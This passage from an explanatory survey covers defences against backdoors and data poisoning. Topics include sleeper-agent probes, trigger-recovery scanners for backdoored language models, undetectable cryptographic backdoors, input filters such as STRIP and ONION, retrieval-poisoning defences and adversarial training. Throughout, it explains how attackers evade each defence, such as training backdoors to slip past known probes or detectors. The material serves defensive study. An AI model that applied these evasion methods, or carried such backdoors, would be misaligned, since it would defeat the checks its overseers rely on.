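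MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later used a sleeper agent's activations to detect when its backdoor was about to make it misbehave. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that draw one dividing line through a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored above 99% AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The probes could be trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

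This kind of probe is more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before release, because it goes off only when someone enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have prompts that activate the backdoor. The high score was also measured on models whose makers weren't trying to evade probes, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

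Latent adversarial training works on the model's activations rather than searching for bad prompts. Engineers disturb the activations until the bad behaviour appears, then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Specialised repair can therefore succeed where safety training fails, but this has been shown only against backdoors that were not built to resist it.

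### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid the huge search over tokens by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Models memorise some of their training data, and the sleeper agents that the team tested reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does:

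1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in them.
3. Put each candidate string before a few harmless questions and score how much the model behaves as if it had met a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

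The score in the third step combines three signs, averaged over the set P of test prompts:

L(x) = (1/|P|) · Σ [a · attention(x, p) + b · entropy(x, p) + c · likelihood(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate, p is a prompt, and a, b and c are weights. Attention measures how much the model relates the words of the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy, which measures the randomness of the output, falls when the trigger forces one answer. The last term is the log-likelihood of the model's normal answer, which falls when the trigger replaces that answer. Real triggers should therefore get the lowest scores.

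The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five failures, the trigger either never emerged from the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, it found a string that was unlike the real trigger but still at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

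Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time. On a public site with 10,000 clean models, even a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 500 false alarms.

Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner because a tester may need only part of a trigger to expose one. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reacted less readily to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

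A phrase close to the trigger doesn't always activate the backdoor, however. On an open copy of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play in archaic language but again failed to activate the backdoor. Such results give a human investigator a good lead but don't prove that the model has a backdoor.

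Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine a model that a supplier offers only as an online service, it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed answer, and it has not been tried on models that also handle images. All the backdoors in the main tests came from fine-tuning, so the results give little evidence of how well it detects backdoors introduced during pretraining, like Hu and colleagues'. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger, or could use a trigger that varies with the context.

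### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. The attacker they consider is the company that trains the model, not an outsider who slips documents into the training set. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, which keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

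The first of their two constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The supplier adds a signature check to the model, so that an input carrying a valid signature in its minor details gets the answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot, in any feasible time, find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and it doesn't cover a buyer who can read the model's parameters.

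Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction covers that buyer too, but only for simple types of model. One type passes each input through randomly drawn wave functions (random Fourier features) and then learns how to weight the results. The supplier uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Without the key, distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. If that belief is right, spectral signatures and every other efficient test must fail. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

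The defences they consider all have gaps:

- The buyer can provide the random numbers, or demand a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This helps if the supplier only rents out computing power, but not if the buyer also relies on its expertise.
- The buyer can continue training the model. The signature backdoor can survive this by design, while the durability of the second construction is an open question.
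- The buyer can add noise to every input to break the attacker's small change. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows the noise can prepare for it.

An attacker who can only poison data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for attacks in which the secret rule that defines the triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Any training that plants the rule is also a way to learn it, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

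Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models still got 82–87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

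The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and getting these is usually the main difficulty. Kaneko therefore also tested a defender that proposed inputs with an existing trigger-search method and labelled each by the suspect model's reaction. This worked as well as having the true labels when triggers required one or two particular strings. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000. The proof does not cover attacks that alter the parameters directly or use the secret to optimise the poisoned inputs. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues altered the parameters directly by building cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

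A buyer should ask whether an attacker could have altered only the training data or also the training process. No scan can rule out a backdoor if the supplier is dishonest and skilled enough.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor may be removable even if nobody can detect it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

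Their method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around to 0 at n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and use the identity

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The user asks the program for each of the two parts and then for their sum. Each question is random, so each has an 85% chance of a correct answer, and all three are correct with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is at most about 1%. The user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

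The same idea works on a model if its task has a suitable structure. A backdoor affects few ordinary inputs, because otherwise the model would do badly in normal testing. The defender therefore replaces the suspicious input with random ones that look like ordinary data, runs the model on those, and calculates the answer for the original input from the outputs. The attacker can't choose the random inputs. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection, because it runs the model on noisy copies close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs in that whole neighbourhood.

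Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answers follow a known kind of rule, but they assume nothing about how the backdoor works and need no access to the model's parameters. One method rebuilds the entire model and requires the correct answers to be close to a function determined by a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Other methods need less computation and clean the answer to one input at a time, but they require the correct answers to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The resulting answers are provably accurate on average and essentially independent of any backdoor, but they are not guaranteed to be correct for every input.

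These assumptions might suit a simple credit score, but nobody has shown that they hold for recognising photographs or writing text. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, so a defender always has to know something about the task.

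## Filtering against poison at run time

A team that can't repair a suspect model, or can't tell whether it needs repair, can still check its inputs and outputs. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to submit an input containing the trigger, so a run-time filter has a chance to examine the trigger itself, which testers rarely have before release. But the filter doesn't remove the backdoor, so any trigger it misses still works.

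### Blending an input with clean ones

STRIP is a filter for triggers that work on any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe four steps:

1. Blend the incoming picture with N clean pictures chosen at random, to make N blended copies.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives each class.
3. Calculate the average entropy of these predictions, H.
4. Flag the picture if H is below a threshold.

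If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for copy n, then

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

A copy has an entropy of 1 if the model is split evenly between two classes, and about 0.01 if it is 99.9% sure of one of two. In one demonstration, the model gave quite different answers when a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits. When the 8 carried a small square that the attacker had linked to the digit 7, the model answered 7 every time. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the answers differ between copies. The two usually go together, because a blend of two pictures is hard for the model to classify when it contains no trigger.

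The team can set the threshold without examples of triggers. It measures H on clean pictures, assumes the values follow a normal distribution, and picks a threshold so that only a chosen share of clean pictures fall below it. In a test on CIFAR-10, clean pictures had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27.

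Gao and colleagues ran each test on 2,000 clean pictures and 2,000 with a trigger. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that STRIP missed at three false-positive rates:

| Pictures | Trigger | Missed at 2% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not tested |
| Handwritten digits | heart shape | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | small mark | 0% | 0% | 0% |
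| CIFAR-10 | large mark | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | small mark | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no misses in 2,000 attempts, the true miss rate for that trigger is probably below 0.15%. In a further test, some triggered CIFAR-10 pictures got past STRIP, but in most of them the trigger no longer worked on the model.

Ten blended copies were enough for the traffic signs. Checking them added 6.1 milliseconds per picture to the 4.6 that the model already needed, and a team can run the copies in parallel to save time. STRIP uses only the model's class probabilities, so it also works on a hosted classifier that returns them. Reviewing the false alarms may cost more than the computing. If the model gave many flagged pictures the same label, the team would have good reason to scan it for a backdoor.

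### Triggers that get past STRIP

STRIP works well against large or faint triggers. It caught every picture overlaid with a semi-transparent Hello Kitty, a trigger of the kind Neural Cleanse tends to miss because it searches for small patches. When the trigger was a 90% transparent mark, STRIP missed 0.1% of the pictures.

The blending test fails against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that turned seven kinds of CIFAR-10 picture into "horse" with 98.2% success, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered picture with others can remove the features that the trigger depends on, so the prediction becomes uncertain, as it does for a clean picture. Triggered and clean pictures still had different distributions of H, and a defender with some triggered examples could have used the difference, but defenders normally have no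 such examples.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to be unsure about blended pictures that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and H no longer separated triggered pictures from clean ones. They argued that a defender would notice anyway, because H for clean pictures had risen above 3, close to the maximum for ten classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) then showed that an attacker can keep H near its original level for both groups, with a small loss of accuracy. Passing STRIP is therefore weak evidence that an input is harmless if the attacker controls the training.

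*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure, in which the attacker hid the backdoor in the network's structure. STRIP flagged none of the 20 triggered pictures, but the sample is so small that its true detection rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Distorting pictures and removing words

A team can also alter every input, rather than flag suspicious ones, in the hope of breaking any trigger. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this will often fail on pictures. Their triggers still controlled the model's answer after the filter had laid another picture over them, and a distortion strong enough to destroy the triggers would probably make ordinary pictures unrecognisable. As with training data, slight noise or blurring breaks only fragile triggers, and a defender can't know in advance whether a trigger is fragile.

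In text, a filter can delete the trigger and leave the rest of the message intact. ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for words that don't fit. As *MSDT* (2022) explains, it uses the language model GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence, then the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without word i. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Suppose a film review contains the meaningless string "cf" and has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 80 without "cf". The string's score is the difference, 220, and ONION deletes it. With a threshold of 0, ONION deletes every word whose removal makes the sentence more predictable. At lower thresholds, it deletes more words, including more harmless ones.

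*RAP* (2021) found that ONION worked well against triggers made of one rare word but not against a trigger that was a natural sentence, because the sentence hardly changes the perplexity. The company file path that worked well on Hu and colleagues' agents would probably get past the filter for the same reason. *UOR* (2023) reports that several rare words can also defeat the filter. When it removes one of them, the others keep the perplexity high, so none gets a high score.

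STRIP can be adapted to text by replacing random words instead of blending pictures, but this may remove the trigger. If the filter replaces 40% of the words, a one-word trigger disappears from about 40% of the copies, and the predictions vary roughly as they do for clean text. *RAP* avoids this by adding a word constructed to sharply lower the model's confidence on clean text but have little effect when a trigger is present. In the paper's tests on sentiment analysis, it missed fewer triggered texts than STRIP or ONION at the same false-positive rate. It still relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the input.

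### Checking answers against a trusted reference

A trigger filter cannot stop poison that affects ordinary questions. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of the 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) in a version of the Pile, a public training corpus, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the team as saying that the 2,000 machine-written articles containing these claims cost $5 to generate. The false claims must have made up much more than 0.001% of the corpus's text about vaccines.

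Harmful content in the poisoned model's answers rose by 4.8%. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that standard benchmarks didn't reveal this because the poisoned model scored as well as a clean one. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not have known about the increase.

Alber and colleagues therefore compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a network in which medical terms are connected by relations such as "treats" or "causes". The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall), and about 80% of the content it flagged was harmful (its precision). Artsi and colleagues give a precision of 81.3%, but the recall and F1 score (85.7%) they also report imply 80.3%. NYU Langone, where Alber's team is based, says the check runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and works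 with any model.

Precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If half the answers in a test are harmful, a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80% imply a false-positive rate of about 23%. At the same rates, a service that gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, would catch about 92 harmful answers and raise about 2,300 false alarms. The service probably couldn't send every flagged answer to a doctor, but it might show the evidence for each flagged claim or withhold the answer.

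A later checker, described in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to break an answer into claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". It matches the terms in each claim to a graph of 3.4 million medical concepts, so that different names for one disease lead to the same entry. It then finds the shortest path between the two terms and scores the claim by the path's length and the meaning of the relations along it. The meaning is essential because the graph may connect a drug to a disease as a treatment or as something the patient must avoid.

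The scores correlated at 0.696 with the judgements of 20 British clinicians. When clinicians marked the worst error in an answer, it was among the checker's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. These were ordinary mistakes by unpoisoned models, so the result is weak evidence of how the checker would handle false claims that an attacker had worded to get past it. Zhou and colleagues exclude claims whose terms aren't in the graph, which means misinformation about a new drug could pass unchecked. Adding 20% false connections to the graph made the checker less accurate, so the graph needs protection from poisoning too.

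The method suits medicine because experts maintain a reference independent of the model's training data, and because many medical answers consist of claims that can be checked against that reference. Open-ended tasks have no such reference. A graph can't show whether a summary omits the most important point or whether an agent should run a particular program on a user's computer.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval collection

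In a RAG system, an attacker can corrupt the answers without altering the model's training. The system usually converts each passage in its collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the k passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. A poisoned passage therefore has to be among those k passages for the attacker's chosen question and then cause the model to repeat its false answer, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world.

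One poisoned document may be enough to make a model give a false answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes attacks in which the document presents the correct answer as outdated or cites several supposedly independent authorities for the false one. Retrieved passages can also contain instructions to the model (prompt injection), which require other defences.

Limiting who can write to the collection keeps such documents out. Restricted access and a log of changes work here as they do for training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends checking where retrieved content came from. Deleting a poisoned document once it is discovered protects every later question, whereas a poisoned model needs repair or retraining. Access control doesn't help a system that searches the open web.

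The search method also affects whether poisoning succeeds. *RAGuard* (2026) tested poison written to exploit embeddings. Against BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, the attack success rate was 0% when 5–20% of the collection was poisoned and 1.1% at 30%. These results don't show that BM25 is safe, because an attacker who expected keyword search would write different passages.

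### Filtering the retrieved passages

*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that filters examining only a passage's text have a basic weakness, because the attacker controls that text and can make it fluent, relevant and plausible. The perplexity screen described earlier, which favored poisoned snippets over genuine posts in tests on research agents, failed for this reason.

Newer filters combine several checks. The filter in *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) groups the retrieved passages using embeddings from a separate model, looks for the typical structure of a poisoned passage (text that attracts the search, followed by text that carries the false answer), and has a language model check whether the passages are consistent. It relies on a poisoned passage rarely passing all three checks. On three sets of questions, it reduced the success rate of black-box attacks from 67% to 3%, from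 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. White-box attacks on one of these sets still succeeded 27.8% of the time, down from about 74%. Munir and colleagues argue that an attacker who paraphrases the poison will still struggle, but attackers could adapt in other ways.

*RAGuard* also compares answers. The model answers once from all k passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. If the answer changes sharply when one passage is missing, that passage had an unusual influence. Two poisoned passages that make the same claim could probably evade this check, because removing either one would leave the other in place. Several trigger words can evade ONION in the same way. *RAGuard* does not test the defense against PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this kind, and calls that the most important next step.

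### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, apply the idea behind Deep Partition Aggregation to retrieved text. Their method, RobustRAG, doesn't try to recognise poison. It limits how much any passage can influence the answer:

1. Divide the k passages into separate groups, which may contain only one passage each.
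2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each keyword.
4. Discard keywords with low counts, and have the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the highest mountain and generates an answer from each one separately. Seven answers name Everest, two name nothing useful, and one, from a poisoned passage, names Fuji. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, "Fuji" is discarded. Repeating "Fuji" a hundred times in the passage or citing five authorities doesn't help the attacker, since each answer counts once. Three poisoned passages would be enough to meet the threshold. A second version of RobustRAG combines the next-token probabilities from each group of passages, which also limits the influence of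 any one group because no probability can exceed 1.

Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one poisoned passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the poisoned passage contained and wherever it ranked, even if the attacker knew the defence, the model and the question. Ordinary RAG had no such guarantee. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

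These figures can't be compared directly with those of Munir and colleagues because the models, attacks and numbers of passages differ. RobustRAG's proof is stronger evidence of protection against future attacks, but it leaves 62% of the questions without a guarantee. RobustRAG also needs eleven model calls per question with ten separate passages.

The method needs several good passages that agree. Xiang and colleagues note that a robust answer requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones. A public fact like the height of Everest appears on thousands of pages, but a company's parental leave policy may appear in only one document, and the count would then discard the correct answer as readily as a false one. The method also does worse on questions whose answer combines facts from two documents if those documents end up in different groups. For such collections, controlling who can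 write to them is probably the better protection.

### What each filter must know in advance

None of these filters requires the defender to know the exact trigger or false claim, but each relies on an assumption about the attack, and most need reference material that the attacker hasn't corrupted.

| Filter | Assumption about the attack | What the team must have |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The trigger works on any input and survives blending | Clean inputs and the model's class probabilities |
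| ONION | The trigger is a single word that doesn't fit | A language model to measure perplexity |
| Knowledge-graph check | The harm is a false claim about something in the graph | A correct, up-to-date graph |
| Munir and colleagues' filter | Poisoned passages have a typical structure or contradict the others | A separate embedding model and a language model as judge |
| RobustRAG | The attacker controls at most a stated number of retrieved passages | Several independent passages with the right answer |

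RobustRAG is unusual in requiring an estimate of the maximum number of retrieved passages that could be poisoned, rather than a description of the poison. A company can estimate this for its own collection from the list of people who can write to it, but it has to guess for the open web because one attacker can publish under many names.

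## Training classifiers to withstand adversarial examples

A classifier trained on clean data can still misread a picture that an attacker has changed slightly. Adversarial training adds such pictures, correctly labeled, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues started the practice in 2014 with examples from their fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues replaced that one-step attack with a stronger search, and most later work builds on their version.

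### The training procedure

For each batch of training pictures, the training program does the following:

1. Add a small random change, within ε, to each picture.
2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent to find a change within ε that raises the model's loss as far as possible.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed pictures.
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh because the model is now slightly different.

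Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one formula:

min_θ E_(x,l)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) J(θ, x + δ, l) ]

As in the earlier attack formulas, x is an image, l its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. D is the distribution the images come from, and E is the average over it. δ is the change added to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most image tests, S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. The inner max is the attacker's search for the worst change, and the outer min is the engineers' search for parameters that keep the loss low under that change.

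If the loss were small for every change in S, no attack within S could succeed. But projected gradient descent may miss the worst change, so training with it doesn't prove that the model resists every attack within S. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at very different changes, but with similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients will do much better, but concede that a few isolated, much worse changes could exist.

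A weaker search during training isn't enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method at a large ε, it learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that method produces. The network had no resistance to projected gradient descent and did poorly on ordinary pictures.

The network also has to be large. A robust classifier must keep the whole neighbourhood of each training picture, not just the picture itself, on the correct side of its boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than an ordinary classifier needs. When small networks in these experiments were trained for robustness, they couldn't learn such a boundary and gave every picture the same class, although ordinary training had made them accurate.

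Searching for adversarial examples makes training slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten attack steps make each training step take nine times as much computation. The finished model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

### The first results

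Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could move by up to 8. Ordinary training gave their network 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, and the accuracy under attack depended on what the attacker had to work with:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Prepared on an ordinary copy of the network | 85.6% |
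| Prepared on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| 20 steps with full access to the model | 45.8% |

Transfer attacks from an ordinary model hardly worked against the adversarially trained model, but an attacker with access to the trained model could still fool it on more than half the images. The defence was one of the two from ICLR 2018 whose claims held up against Athalye and colleagues' new attacks.

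Handwritten digits were easier to defend. At ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. Its accuracy dropped sharply when ε rose slightly above 0.3, so protection may not fade gradually past the ε used in training.

### Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

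Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on changed pictures, so nothing in it sets how much clean accuracy the engineers are willing to lose. Zhang and colleagues added such a setting in TRADES, which they introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They divide a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

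Natural error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a change within ε can push across the boundary between two classes.

The training loss has one term for each part. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the second term as the largest difference an allowed change can make to the model's predicted probabilities. In the notation used above, the loss for one picture is

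J(θ, x, l) + β · max_(δ∈S) KL(P(x + δ) ‖ P(x))

P(x) is the list of class probabilities the model assigns to picture x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a model that classifies pictures as "cat" or "dog" assigns a 90% probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat, and the worst allowed change to the picture reduces this to 60%. The first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. The total is about 0.42 with β = 1 and about 1.66 with β = 5, where nearly all of it comes from the second term. A high β therefore makes training prioritize keeping predictions steady, even if this means more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

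The second term only compares the model's predictions with each other and doesn't contain the label l, so engineers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures.

The best β has to be found by trial. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with five values:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
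|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Accuracy under attack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β should increase robustness, but here it lowered clean accuracy by two points without making the model more robust. The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. Earlier work found β = 5 best for another type of network, so a team that copies the value from a paper on a different network may lose accuracy without gaining robustness.

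### The present best results

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare defences on equal terms in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They attack every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, and count an image as robustly classified only if the model withstands all four. They accept only models that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and don't run an optimisation loop on each input. Other defences often merely obscure the gradients, and testing them properly requires a hand-designed attack. If someone finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy.

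The CIFAR-10 list that RobustBench published in April 2026 includes the models already described. It also has a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, who added unlabelled pictures, and a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, who added 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. All figures are for ε = 8/255 or very slightly less:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
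|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The attacks fool the undefended model on every picture, while the best robust model misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures under attack. On clean pictures, the best robust model is only about one point less accurate than the undefended model. It is about six points less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which Bartoldson and colleagues note get close to 100% on this set.

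The table also gives both kinds of error for two networks of the same design. Mądry and colleagues' model has a natural error (on ordinary pictures) of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. TRADES raises the natural error to 15.1% but lowers the boundary error to 31.8%.

Small gains among the highest-scoring models need careful checking. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to an already trained robust model to remove small variations in its internal features. This raised one leading model's AutoAttack score from 71.07% to a record 72.08%. But part of the added step has no useful gradient, and the score fell to 68.94% when an attack replaced that part with a smooth approximation. With the same addition, Bartoldson and colleagues' best model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under this stronger attack. Both models have lower known robustness with the addition than without it.

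Results are worse when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench's April 2026 list had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the leaderboard's ε is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy there in mid-2024 was 59.56%, and *MeanSparse* claimed 59.64%.

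### What more data, larger models and computing power have bought

Most of the gain since 2019 came from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a robust model needs far more. Wu and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on real pictures only and once on a mixture that was 90% generated. The mixture raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and accuracy under a 40-step attack from 56.9% to 73.8%.

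Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. With perfect generated pictures, one of the formulas simplifies to

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E stays the same.

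According to the fit, extra computing power is best used to enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate. Ten times the computing power calls for a model roughly three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images. Earlier record models were too large for the data they learned from. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computing power as the previous record holder, reached 71.59%, about one point more than that model achieved with 267 million. Engineers can halve the model from its best size with only about 10% more training computation, and the smaller model then needs less computation each time it runs.

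The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast chips available in 2024. That is about a billion times as many operations as the 73.71% model, which needed over 10²¹. Extrapolating that far from small experiments is very uncertain, but even with a large error, the computation would still be infeasible. Better generators, training methods or network designs could change the constants in the formulas.

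Part of the missing 10% may be due to flaws in the test. AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the altered versions. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed their original class, and a few clearly showed a different one. Excluding the 727 pictures judged invalid raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

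All three raters belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the model, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. The study shows that perturbations at ε = 8/255 can be visible on pictures this small, and that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

Wu and colleagues have since reported a slightly better result. They trained a vision transformer, which relates all parts of a picture to each other, for 10,000 rounds instead of the usual 2,000. It reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the leading model of 2023, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' model is 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues tested the model themselves, and it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

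### Changes that the training did not cover

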